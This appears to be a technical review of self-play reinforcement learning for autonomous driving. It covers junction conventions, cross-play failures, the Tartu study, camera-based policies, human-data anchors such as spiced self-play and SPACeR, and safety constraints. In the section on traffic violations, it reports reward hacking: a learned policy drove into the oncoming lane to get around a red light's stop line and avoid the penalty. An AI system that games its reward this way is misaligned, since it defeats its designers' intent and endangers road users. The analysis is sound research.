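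The amount of training is harder to equalise. A policy that drives eleven cars collects up to eleven times as much experience per world as one that drives only the ego vehicle. If both versions get the same number of ego-vehicle steps, the self-play version trains on more data in total, and if both get the same total, it trains on fewer ego-vehicle steps. The researchers would have to run the comparison both ways and report the computing time for each.

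## The Tartu study: relying on other drivers to cooperate

Two cars approach a junction, one on a main road and one on a side road, and they will collide if neither slows down. Each driver can go or yield. The table gives invented payoffs, with the main-road driver's payoff first.

| | Side-road car goes | Side-road car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road car goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| Main-road car yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

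Suppose everyone follows the convention "main road first". The main-road driver earns 2 by going and would earn 0 by yielding. The side-road driver earns 1 by yielding and would lose 10 by going. Neither has a reason to change, so the convention is stable. The same calculation with the roles swapped shows that "side road first" is stable too. A population of identical drivers can follow either convention for years without a collision.

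Suppose a car that learned "main road first" is put among drivers who follow "side road first". When it is on the main road, both cars go and crash, and when it is on the side road, both wait. If it spends half its time on each kind of road, its average payoff falls from 1.5 to −5. Its training would not have revealed the problem, because every driver it met there also followed "main road first".

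### Policies that fail with strangers

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) formally define two conventions as incompatible if the result is no longer an equilibrium when one participant follows one and everyone else follows the other. In their traffic experiment, ten simulated drivers on a grid each gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another driver. Across 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A driver scored much lower when placed among nine drivers from a run that had settled on the other side.

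Pairing policies from separate training runs is called cross-play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right when they meet. The side is random in each run, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Agents can also develop private signals. In the cooking game of *OvercookedV2* (2025), self-play agents learned to communicate by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unknown partner, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong recipe.

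Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, call the general problem of cooperating with a partner the agent has never practised with zero-shot coordination. Their training method uses known symmetries of a task to avoid arbitrary choices, such as between left and right, and it improved scores with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. It would probably help less at the junction. A main road and a side road are not mirror images, so symmetry gives no reason to reject either convention.

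The junction table exaggerates the danger in one respect, because its drivers choose once and at the same moment, whereas real drivers can watch each other for several seconds and change their minds. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, adapted a policy from Boston to Singapore by self-play in five separate runs, then tested cross-play by mixing drivers from different runs. The success rates in self-play and cross-play differed by at most 0.3 percentage points across 19 stages of training.

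Wang and colleagues credit this to human driving data, which kept every run close to the same driving style, so the result is weak evidence about self-play without such data. Their policies also succeeded less often when the other cars replayed recorded human trajectories. They attribute the drop to the loss of shared conventions, but replayed cars can't react to anyone, which would lower the success rate by itself.

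### A policy for one city

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia trained drivers by self-play with no human driving data. Their August 2026 study largely follows Gigaflow's approach, but they used a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes because they eventually want to drive a real car there.

Each training episode takes place in an area 200 metres square and lasts 20 to 40 seconds. It starts with 32 policy-controlled vehicles, ranging in size from a bicycle to a bus. There are also up to 48 stationary vehicles near the roadside, and pedestrians cross the road along fixed paths without reacting to the vehicles.

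A driver earns 0.25 points for each waypoint on its route. A collision costs

C × (1 + 0.1v),

where v is the speed in metres per second and C is the driver's collision weight, drawn between 0 and 1. Crossing a red light's stop line costs up to 1 point. Crossing the line at a stop or yield sign costs nothing. The map doesn't distinguish the two signs, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers did not want the car to stop there unless another vehicle had to go first.

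The Tartu researchers trained two networks, one based on Deep Sets and the other a Transformer. In the tests, they set every reward weight to its maximum, which should produce the most careful driving.

### Who yields at a junction

Sisask and colleagues built 63 tests of the situation in the payoff table. In each test, two copies of the Transformer policy approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. They would have collided if both had kept a constant speed.

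There were no collisions in the 63 tests. The main-road car yielded in 59 per cent of them and the side-road car in the other 41 per cent, so neither road always had priority. The copies may be using cues such as speed or distance to settle who goes first, but the study does not identify the cues. With only 63 tests, 59 per cent is too close to an even split to show a real preference for the side road.

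The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the tests. The outcome changed in only one test, where the side-road car now yielded when it had not before. So there is no evidence that the policy uses stop lines to decide who goes first.

A human on the main road normally expects a car behind a stop line to wait. If the policy went first from the side road 59 per cent of the time and neither driver adjusted, its average payoff would be 0.59 × (−10) + 0.41 × 1, or about −5.5. This is a worst case, because the policy chooses a new action every tenth of a second and can brake if the other car keeps coming. But avoiding a collision in the tests depended on two drivers with the same training, and the tests did not measure how well one of them would manage with a human.

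### Pedestrians and last-minute lane changes

At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39 per cent of 64 tests. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it did the following:

| Response to a crossing pedestrian | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the crosswalk | 14% |
| Drove across behind the pedestrian | 71% |
| Drove across in front of the pedestrian | 15% |

Sisask and colleagues count the first two rows as yielding, which gives 85 per cent. Driving behind a pedestrian is efficient if the pedestrian keeps walking, as those in training always did. A real pedestrian may stop or step back when a car approaches, so driving this way could be dangerous outside the simulator.

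The policy was better at choosing lanes. It began 128 tests in the wrong lane for its next turn and turned from the wrong lane only once. It usually moved over almost immediately for right turns, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn. Changing lanes that late works only if there happens to be a gap or another driver makes room.

### Deadlocks

In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle when another was coming the other way. Both drivers braked in time, but then neither cleared the way, which is the outcome worth 0 to each driver in the payoff table. CARLA's rule-based driver did nothing to resolve the deadlock, whereas in training the oncoming driver would usually have been a copy of the policy that could also manoeuvre. The policy got stuck in 17 per cent of CARLA scenarios, either in this way or in tight turns unlike those on its training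 map.

Two identical cars can get stuck as well. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of automated vehicles from the same company blocking each other at narrow junctions and in car parks. If two identical cars are in exactly symmetrical positions and choose by a fixed rule, they will either both go or both wait.

Random choices would eventually break the tie, but not efficiently. If the drivers in the junction game can't tell which of them is on the main road, the only equilibrium in which both use the same rule is for each to go with probability 2/13, because a driver then does equally well on average by going or yielding. On a single attempt, there is a 72 per cent chance that both wait and a 2.4 per cent chance that they crash.

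Qi and colleagues propose a method that keeps both solutions open until the cars meet. Each car estimates which solution the other is leaning toward and shifts its own choice to match, so a small initial difference quickly grows into a decision. They prove that this works for two cars under certain conditions, provided the other driver is willing to accept one of the solutions. Junctions with more cars remain to be studied.

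### The gap to Gigaflow

The Tartu policies did much worse than Gigaflow on the same benchmarks. For CARLA, the table gives the driving score, with the percentage of the route completed in brackets.

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, public test routes | 30 (56) | 29 (84) | 93 (97) |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 (52) | 17 (80) | 99 (99) |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 (36) | 23 (67) | 92 (99) |
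| Waymax score | 93.61 | 96.35 | 99.16 |

The Transformer completed far more of each CARLA route than the Deep Sets policy but had a clearly higher driving score only on Longest6. A car that gets further passes more lights and stop signs, so it has more chances to lose points for traffic offences. On Waymax, which has no such penalty, the Transformer did better than Deep Sets, colliding in 2.20 per cent of scenes against 4.32 per cent. Gigaflow collided in 0.43 per cent.

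The Transformer's low CARLA scores came mostly from breaking traffic rules and leaving the planned route. It left the route in 45 per cent of scenarios. In some of these, stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint and the policy drove off in another direction. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did.

Gigaflow had the advantage of training on variants of the CARLA maps, and its networks have about ten times as many weights as those in the Tartu study. Network size may not be the main reason for Gigaflow's better results, because Sisask and colleagues found little benefit from larger networks in preliminary experiments.

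### Bad rewards, mismatched tests and misjudged drivers

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations and 110 red-light violations in CARLA:

| What happened | Share | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a stop sign with nobody to yield to | 62% of 117 | No reward for stopping |
| Yielded, but stopped before or after the sign | 24% of 117 | No reward for stopping at the line |
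| Failed to stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% of 117 | Missing reward, misjudged driver, or both |
| Crossed the line before the light turned red | 84% of 110 | Different rules in training and CARLA |
| Drove around the red light's stop line | 16% of 110 | Loophole in the reward |

Most of these violations have little to do with other drivers. The training simulator penalises a car that touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes, a rule the policy had no way to learn.

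The last row is a case of reward hacking, where a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. A red light's stop line covers only the lanes that enter the junction, so the policy moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and avoided the penalty.

The reward formula gives this detour only a small penalty. With all weights at their maximum, crossing a red line deducts 1 point. If the simulator compares the car's heading with the direction of the oncoming lane, driving the wrong way deducts about 0.025 points per tenth of a second, or 0.5 for a two-second detour. For half the drivers in training, the weight on heading was at most a tenth of the maximum, so they lost 0.05 points or less for the same detour.

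Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red, which would remove the benefit of going around the line. They can't explain why Gigaflow ran so few red lights, since they believe it used much the same rule.

Better rewards would help less when the policy misjudges another driver. The Transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA. In two it failed to yield at a four-way stop, in three it was passing in the oncoming lane, and five were side-swipes. In the other five, another car hit it from behind or head-on, or the cars were already touching at the start.

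The researchers also reviewed 56 failures in Waymax. In 14 per cent, a vehicle ahead or coming from the side braked and the policy's car hit it. In 11 per cent, the policy's car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. These cases fit the researchers' conclusion that the policy relies too heavily on others to cooperate. But 32 per cent were collisions with the edge of the road, and in 20 per cent a vehicle appeared in front of or inside the policy's car.

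### One careless driver is enough

The drivers in training have random collision weights, so some lose more points than others for a crash. At 10 metres per second, a driver with a weight of 0.1 loses only 0.2 points for a collision, less than the 0.25 it gains at a waypoint.

Sisask and colleagues analysed collisions in the last tenth of the Transformer's training. At least one driver had a weight below 0.1 in 49 per cent of these collisions, compared with 19 per cent of random pairs. The other driver's weight had little effect unless it was also low. Pairs with both weights below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but had 8 per cent of the collisions.

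If the 49 per cent includes those 8 per cent, pairs with exactly one low-weight driver made up 18 per cent of all pairs but had 41 per cent of the collisions. Pairs with no low-weight driver made up 81 per cent of all pairs and had 51 per cent of the collisions. On that reading, a pair with exactly one low-weight driver was about 3.6 times as likely to collide as a pair with none.

The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because a collision ended a driver's run only if that driver's weight was at least 0.5. Drivers with weights below 0.5 could continue and collide again.

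Avoiding the edge of the road depends much more on the driver alone. Drivers with very low weights for leaving the road hit the edge more often, but all drivers with weights above 0.25 avoided it equally well. But a high collision weight gave a driver little protection from careless drivers. Giving a real car the maximum weight would therefore not make up for other drivers who don't yield when the policy expects them to. Gigaflow's record of 17.5 years between incidents was measured with every driver at the maximum weight, which avoided this problem.

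### Exact positions and hidden cars

The Tartu policies also receive the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle, including those hidden behind buildings. Sisask and colleagues think a perfect map is realistic for a single city but perfect detection is not, and they want to add hidden objects and sensor errors to training.

Replacing the list of vehicles with camera images after training doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a car approaches a blind corner, and another car is hidden there one time in ten. Driving at full speed earns 1 point if the road is clear and loses 20 if the other car is there, while slowing down always earns 0.5. A policy with perfect information slows down only when the hidden car is there, and averages 0.95.

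A camera-based student that copies this policy gets the same image in both cases. It therefore learns to keep driving 90 per cent of the time, whether or not a car is there, and scores an average of −0.94 points. A policy that learns directly from rewards with the same camera would do better by always slowing down, which scores 0.5 points.

### TerraTransfer: learning to drive before learning to see

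*TerraTransfer* describes a student of this kind. A teacher first learns by self-play over 2.4 billion simulated kilometres, using exact scene information. The researchers then freeze the teacher and replace the parts that encode roads and other vehicles with a network that processes camera images, while keeping the parts that choose actions.

The new network learns from 1.83 million recorded moments, about 51 hours, each with a camera image and a description of the scene. It is trained to match the teacher's action probabilities for every image, and to treat two scenes as similar when the teacher does. Adding the second goal raised its score from 0.319 to 0.490.

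These scores come from HUGSIM, a benchmark with photorealistic scenes reconstructed from real recordings. They run from 0 to 1, and the researchers adapted the formula to judge the path the car drove instead of the path it planned. The teacher scored 0.520, so the student lost little by switching to cameras. The best earlier camera-based system scored 0.452.

On the hardest scenes, however, the student scored 0.150, below the earlier system's 0.255. Other vehicles in these scenes may deliberately drive into the ego vehicle, and the student responded so cautiously that it often failed to complete its route. Even the teacher, which had perfect information, completed only 24 per cent of the route on average. The student also ignores brake lights and hand signals, because the teacher learned in a world where other road users were plain boxes.

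*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* describes a variation in which the student drives every car in a simulator that renders simple images, while the teacher supplies the correct path at each step. The student can then learn to recover from its own mistakes, but the teacher still has information that the cameras don't provide.

### Pictura: self-play through cameras

*Pictura* trains its driving policy without a teacher. Its simulator renders simple 96-by-54-pixel images from four cameras on each car, and the policy learns from these images using PPO. Buildings and parked cars hide whatever is behind them. Training covered about 35 million kilometres on CARLA maps.

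The researchers compared this policy with two others that received exact positions. One had the usual inputs, while the other did not receive other vehicles' speeds or its own position and angle within the lane, making it a fairer comparison. The table gives results at normal traffic density.

| Measure | Camera images | Exact positions, fewer inputs | Exact positions, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
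| CARLA maps: at-fault collision rate | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| CARLA maps: red-light violation rate | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| CARLA maps: kilometres per infraction | 11.6 | 27.0 | 33.5 |
| Waymo layouts: at-fault collision rate | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Waymo layouts: off-road rate | 0.014 | 0.143 | 0.067 |
| Waymo layouts: goals reached | 86% | 59% | 72% |

The camera policy did worse on the CARLA maps but best on road layouts from the Waymo dataset, which none of the policies had trained on. The researchers think this is because the simulator draws both kinds of road in the same style, while raw measurements such as lane spacing differ more between them. The Waymo test also used these drawings, and its traffic consisted of copies of the policy, so it did not measure how well the policy would handle real camera images or other kinds of drivers.

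The clearest evidence for training with cameras comes from blind corners. When another car was hidden around the corner, the camera policy approached more slowly than the policy with all inputs. When no car was there, the camera policy was just as cautious, but the policy with all inputs sped up because its inputs showed that the road was clear.

Perfect information may also help explain why the Tartu policy ignored stop lines. Drivers who know exactly where everyone is have less need for rules about who goes first. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained simulated drivers with no reward for obeying traffic lights or staying in lanes. The drivers obeyed the lights more often when traffic was denser and when the simulator randomly removed some of their distance readings. They also kept to lanes more consistently when it removed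 25 or 50 per cent of the readings, but they learned poorly when it removed 75 per cent.

The camera policy in *Pictura* had less information about other cars, yet it ran more red lights. This may be because it often failed to detect the lights, which cover only a few pixels in *Pictura*, whereas Pal and colleagues gave their drivers the state of the light directly.

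## Spiced self-play: correcting the shared policy with human driving data

The drivers in the Tartu study developed their own convention for sharing a junction, because several conventions are stable and the reward does not favour the one people use. Recordings of human traffic show which one that is. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues published a method called spiced self-play, which adds 30 minutes of recorded human driving to about 63 years of self-play in the simulator.

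### A frozen anchor and a penalty

In the first stage, a network learns to imitate human drivers from 200 nine-second scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Cornelisse and colleagues use only the car that recorded each scene, because the data on its movements are the cleanest. They calculate its action at each tenth of a second from the change in its position and heading. The trained network, called the anchor policy, τ, reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of scenes when tested in replayed human traffic.

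In the second stage, the researchers freeze the anchor and train a new policy, π, from random weights. Copies of π control every car, cyclist and pedestrian. Each earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward has no terms for lanes, comfort or courtesy. Training minimises the loss

L = L_PPO + λ · E[ D(τ ‖ π) ]

where L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss, λ is 0.075, and E is the average over the observations that π encounters during self-play. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π's action probabilities are from the anchor's in the same situation:

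D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a | o) · log( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ).

The real actions are small changes in position and heading, but suppose a driver could only yield or go. The anchor yields with probability 0.7 and the policy with probability 0.1. The divergence is

0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.1) + 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.9) = 1.36 − 0.33 = 1.03,

which adds 0.077 to the loss after multiplication by λ. If the policy yielded half the time, the divergence would be only 0.08. As the policy's probability of yielding approaches 0, the divergence grows without limit, so the policy can't entirely give up something that the anchor often does.

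If this is simplified to a single decision, training maximises the expected reward minus 0.075 times the divergence. If yielding and going earn the same reward, the policy copies the anchor and yields 70 per cent of the time. If going earns 0.05 points more, it yields 53 per cent of the time. If going causes a crash and earns 1 point less, it yields 98 per cent of the time. The penalty therefore has most influence where the options earn nearly the same reward, as two stable conventions do. Where a mistake loses a lot of reward, the reward dominates, so a policy can end up driving much better than its anchor.

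### Thirty minutes of data among replayed humans

Self-play ran for 20 billion steps, which takes about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies with human replay in 10,000 scenes held back from training. In each scene, the policy drove the car that had made the recording. For comparison, they also tested a version of the imitation model SMART trained on the whole Waymo training set, or 52 days of driving. The table gives the percentage of scenes with each kind of incident.

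| Policy | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, to less than half the imitation model's rate. More data made no clear difference, as the gaps between 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are within the margins of error. SMART needed far more data, and when trained on the same 30 minutes, it had at-fault collisions in 12.5 per cent of scenes.

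The results in the other two columns are less favourable. With 10 minutes of data, the overall collision rate rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent, even though at-fault collisions fell. Off-road events roughly doubled in every spiced policy. Assuming no scene had both kinds of incident, the share of scenes with a collision or an off-road event was 3.3 per cent without human data, 3.4 per cent with 30 minutes, 2.8 per cent with three hours and 2.5 per cent with 30 hours.

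Some of the off-road events may not be driving errors. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' actions in the simulator, the car left the road in 1.2 per cent of scenes, partly because the simulator rounds each action. A policy that stays close to human paths may leave the road for the same reasons.

The rule for assigning fault also affects the main result. A collision counts against the policy only if the other vehicle is in front of the policy's car and the policy's car is moving toward it. If the policy pulls out of a side road and a car on the main road hits its side, the collision counts as the other driver's fault, even though the policy failed to yield, which is the kind of error that human data should correct. The figures for all collisions include such cases, but also the avoidable rear-end collisions typical of human replay.

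The 30 minutes cover only the examples used to fit the anchor. The self-play stage took its maps, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of recordings. This information is much easier to collect than demonstrations of good driving, but the amount of it mattered a great deal. With the same 30-minute anchor and only 10 scenes for self-play, at-fault collisions occurred in 14 per cent of tests.

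### Slower driving and lighter impacts

Adding human data raised the policy's average time to finish a scene from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds. The reward encourages hurrying because its discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second makes a goal worth 0.68 points after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4. The spiced policies also kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and yielded more at junctions, though these last observations come from watching videos.

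Their collisions were also less violent. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated each car's change in velocity at impact, a good predictor of injury. The maximum fell from 14.8 metres per second without human data to 7.4 with it. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when the change exceeds 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second). The share of at-fault collisions above that threshold fell from 23.3 per cent (about 50 of 213) to 2.0 per cent (about one of 62).

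The reported averages, 2.10 and 1.78 metres per second, suggest a much smaller improvement, but 2.10 is inconsistent with the other figures. If 23.3 per cent of impacts were above 6.7 metres per second and another 38.3 per cent were above 2.2, the average must be at least 2.4.

### Difficult scenes and IDM traffic

Most Waymo scenes require little coordination, so the researchers selected the 200 test scenes in which the recording car's path crossed the most other paths, and ran each one ten times. This is the only set for which they report results with IDM traffic.

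| Human data | At fault, human replay (%) | At fault, IDM (%) | All collisions, human replay (%) | All collisions, IDM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| 10 minutes | 3.0 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 30 minutes | 2.6 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 hours | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 30 hours | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 52 days (SMART) | 2.7 | – | 5.4 | – |

Human data helped less in IDM traffic. With three hours of data, the at-fault rate was hardly lower than with none. The policy reached its goal without incident in 89 per cent of IDM runs, whether it had no human data, 30 minutes or three hours. IDM cars don't follow human conventions, so learning those conventions helps the policy less there.

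The spiced policies' lead over SMART in at-fault collisions also disappeared. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their policies still beat SMART by the same margins on these scenes, but SMART's rate was 2.7 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for the policy with 30 minutes of data and 2.8 per cent for the one with three hours. The spiced policies did complete far more of the scenes than SMART. The uncertainty is also larger than the published margins of error of about 0.4 points, because Cornelisse and colleagues seem to have counted ten runs of one scene as ten independent tests.

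### What replayed drivers cannot test

In human replay, the policy has to fit in with recorded drivers who can't react to it. Suppose a recorded driver waited at a junction because the human in the recording car arrived first. If the policy's car arrives two seconds later than that human did, the replayed driver still waits and then sets off at the recorded moment, even if the policy's car is now in the way. The test can therefore show whether the policy anticipates ordinary human movements, but not whether people would understand what its car was about to do, make room for it or take advantage of its cautious driving.

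A comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues shows that the replay test could be misleading on its own. They trained other policies without self-play, directly against replayed humans who could not react to them. These policies had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replay tests, fewer than any spiced policy, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of tests among copies of themselves.

Replay can also exaggerate danger. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared replayed traffic with cars that brake when the ego vehicle blocks their path. Replay inflated the collision rate, mainly because replayed cars ran into the ego vehicle from behind. It also undercounted collisions caused by the ego vehicle, but not by a statistically significant amount. The rear-end collisions support counting at-fault collisions separately. They also make the rise in all collisions with 10 minutes of data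 less alarming, because slower cars are easier to hit from behind when the car behind can't brake.

IDM traffic fills only part of the gap because, according to *nuPlan-R*, IDM cars often behave uncooperatively at junctions, where who goes first matters most. A more demanding test, not yet run on spiced policies, would use reactive drivers with different styles. When Distelzweig and colleagues ran such a test, their self-play policy scored 46, 43 and 40 in aggressive, normal and cautious traffic, down from 59 among copies of itself.

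Spiced self-play raised the WOSAC realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, compared with 0.755 for SMART. This increase is expected, because the method pulls the policy toward human driving and the score measures resemblance to human driving. It does not establish that the policy drives or reacts better. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that models with better realism scores do not necessarily react better when the ego vehicle departs from the recording. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) adds that measures tied to the recorded path penalise planners that do not imitate it, regardless of how well they drive.

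### Human-Regularized PPO

Researchers had already used human anchors to train programs for the board game Diplomacy, which then coordinated better with human players. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, brought the idea to driving. Their method, Human-Regularized PPO, has nearly the same loss:

L = (1 − λ) · L_PPO + λ · D(τ ‖ π),

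with λ = 0.06 in the main results. It also used 30 minutes of demonstrations, so the small amount of human data was not new in 2026.

In 10,000 unfamiliar scenes, Human-Regularized PPO collided in 6.4 per cent of cases among copies of itself and 14.7 per cent among replayed humans. The figures for ordinary PPO were 8.9 and 27.3 per cent. Human data therefore reduced collisions much more among replayed humans than among copies, as one would expect if it corrected the policy's conventions. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledged that replayed drivers do not react, and suggested tests with people driving in virtual reality.

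The regularized policy had also left the road more often than ordinary PPO when driving among replayed humans, in 9.3 per cent of cases compared with 7.0 per cent. Cornelisse and Vinitsky attribute this to the anchor, whose poor actions the policy still partly imitated.

Speed was the main practical limit. The simulator ran at about 2,000 steps a second, and five days of training produced 140 million steps on 200 scenes. The 2026 study used roughly 140 times as many steps and up to 250 times as many scenes. It also varied the amount of human data, which the earlier study kept fixed.

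### SPACeR and a stronger model of human driving

*SPACeR*, from 2025, replaced the simple anchor with a large pretrained model of traffic. This reference model receives the whole scene, including vehicles that an individual driver can't detect. For every road user at every step, it gives a probability for each of 200 short movements. SPACeR uses these probabilities in both the reward and a KL penalty.

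The reward includes the logarithm of the probability that the reference model assigns to the chosen action, multiplied by a weight. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to yielding and 0.3 to going, the logarithm is −0.36 for yielding and −1.20 for going. A policy that maximised only this term would always yield, although real drivers sometimes go. In the experiments, this reward made the policy's behaviour less varied and contributed little to realism.

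SPACeR reverses the direction of the KL penalty in spiced self-play, using D(π ‖ τ) instead of D(τ ‖ π). Its penalty averages over the actions the policy would choose, so it mainly discourages actions that are unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model yields 70% of the time, a policy that never yields receives a penalty of log(1 / 0.3), or 1.20, whereas the penalty in spiced self-play would be infinite. SPACeR therefore penalizes a policy less for dropping one of several human habits.

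Most of the improvement came from the second term, the KL penalty. On WOSAC, a policy trained with only the task reward scored 0.70. Adding the probability reward gave 0.69, while adding the KL penalty instead gave 0.73. The full system reached 0.741, compared with 0.716 for the researchers' version of Human-Regularized PPO and 0.766 for the best imitation model they tested. SPACeR's policy has about 65,000 weights and simulates scenes more than nine times as fast as that imitation model.

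The quality of the reference model mattered surprisingly little. A small reference model that scored 0.636 on realism produced a policy that scored 0.732. This fits the later finding that a weak 30-minute anchor is good enough, though the two studies measured different things.

SPACeR needed less computation to run the finished policy but more to train it. Each training run of 1 billion steps took 24 to 48 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, and memory limited how far the method could scale. Its reference model had also learned from the full Waymo training set. In the main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded movements, so the policy was exposed to human behaviour even apart from the penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues avoided this in 2026 by letting the policy control all road users during self-play, which makes the effect of the anchor easier to isolate.

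### Whose conventions

The anchor in spiced self-play learned from experts driving Waymo's own cars in the United States. These experts may drive differently from ordinary motorists, and they certainly drive differently from people in many other countries.

It is also unclear how many conventions 200 short clips can contain. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that more than 70 per cent of the vehicle paths in their data never crossed another vehicle's path. At that rate, only about 60 of the clips would show a crossing. The policy may have learned mostly about speed and distance from the anchor, and little about who goes first.

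Wang and colleagues studied the use of an anchor from a different city than the one where the policy will drive. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates drivers in Boston and continues training it by self-play on maps of Singapore, with a penalty for departing from the Boston policy. It uses no recorded trajectories from Singapore as demonstrations, although the researchers estimated traffic density and speed limits from local recordings.

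| Policy tested in Singapore | Goals reached (%) | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston policy, unchanged | 42 | 0.680 |
| Imitation of 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55 | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, range of selected versions | 87–94 | 0.757–0.770 |

This large improvement came more from staying on the road than from handling other drivers better. The share of vehicles that failed after leaving the road fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent, while failures involving a collision fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. Singapore drives on the left and Boston on the right, and vehicles using the unchanged policy sometimes met oncoming cars head-on. Yet mirroring the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right raised the policy's success rate by less than 2 percentage points. Lane widths, junction layouts and other differences apparently mattered more than the side of the road.

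Maps don't show local driving habits, such as how long a driver will wait before pushing into a queue. In NOMAD, every simulated driver starts from the same Boston policy, so a Boston habit can persist in the Singapore simulation because all the other simulated drivers share it. Wang and colleagues credit this common starting point for the close agreement between separate training runs, so that agreement is not evidence that the simulated drivers behave like people in Singapore. They acknowledge that local driving culture remains difficult to capture from maps.

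Adding Singapore demonstrations only modestly improved the balance between success and realism. The missing local habits may matter little, or the tests may not be sensitive to them. For example, a few seconds of hesitation at a merge would barely affect a WOSAC score.

### Human data or hand-designed rewards

Cornelisse and colleagues present their method as an alternative to Gigaflow's, which used nine individually tuned reward terms and several kinds of randomisation. In their view, about an hour of recorded driving can replace a long process of trial and error. Designers often don't know which reward formula will produce the behaviour they want, as the Tartu policy's detour around a stop line shows, and nobody has a good formula for courtesy.

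There are also arguments for leaving human data out. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used none in training and beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks. Some rules should not depend on what people usually do, and a designer can inspect a reward term, change it and retrain. An anchor to human driving mixes good habits with bad ones and doesn't show the reasons for either.

The spiced policy has no direct way to learn to stop at a red light. Its inputs describe the vehicle itself, nearby road users and the road, but not the state of traffic lights, and the reward has no term for them. In the anchor's training data, a human waiting at a red light appears as a driver who stops on an open road. Adding the state of the lights to the inputs would help, but a designer would probably still want an explicit penalty for running them, since 200 clips contain few red lights and perhaps none that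 a driver was strongly tempted to run.

The experiments don't show which approach is better, because the policy trained without human data had only the minimal reward. That policy drove very fast, and a penalty for speeding or harsh braking might have achieved part of what the human data did. Cornelisse and colleagues did not train a policy with such a penalty for comparison.

An anchor still needs tuning. λ controls how strongly the policy keeps human habits, both good and bad. Wang and colleagues found that a larger λ made driving more realistic but prevented the policy from adapting fully to the new city, so fewer vehicles reached their goals.

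The two approaches can be combined, since the KL penalty works with any reward. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest making the policy more cautious by including drivers who receive no information about other vehicles, as Gigaflow does. A designer could also write reward terms for red lights and speed limits, and rely on the anchor for matters such as how large a gap to accept at a merge.

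## Safety constraints around a learned policy

Reward terms and human anchors change how often a policy chooses a dangerous action, but they don't rule any action out. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that a penalty cannot guarantee safety and that fixed constraints outside the learned part should provide that guarantee.

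### The penalty for a one-in-a-million accident

Suppose an attempt to overtake has a return between −1 and 1, unless it ends in an accident, which has probability p and a return of −r. Accidents then lower the expected return by about pr. If p is one in a million and r is 100, that is 0.0001 points. A policy that doubles the accident rate loses another 0.0001 points. If a completed overtake has a return of 1 and an abandoned one −1, the policy can make up this loss by completing one more overtake in every 20,000 attempts. For accidents to matter as much as ordinary success and failure, pr has to be around 1 or more, so r has to be at least about 1/p, which is a million points here.

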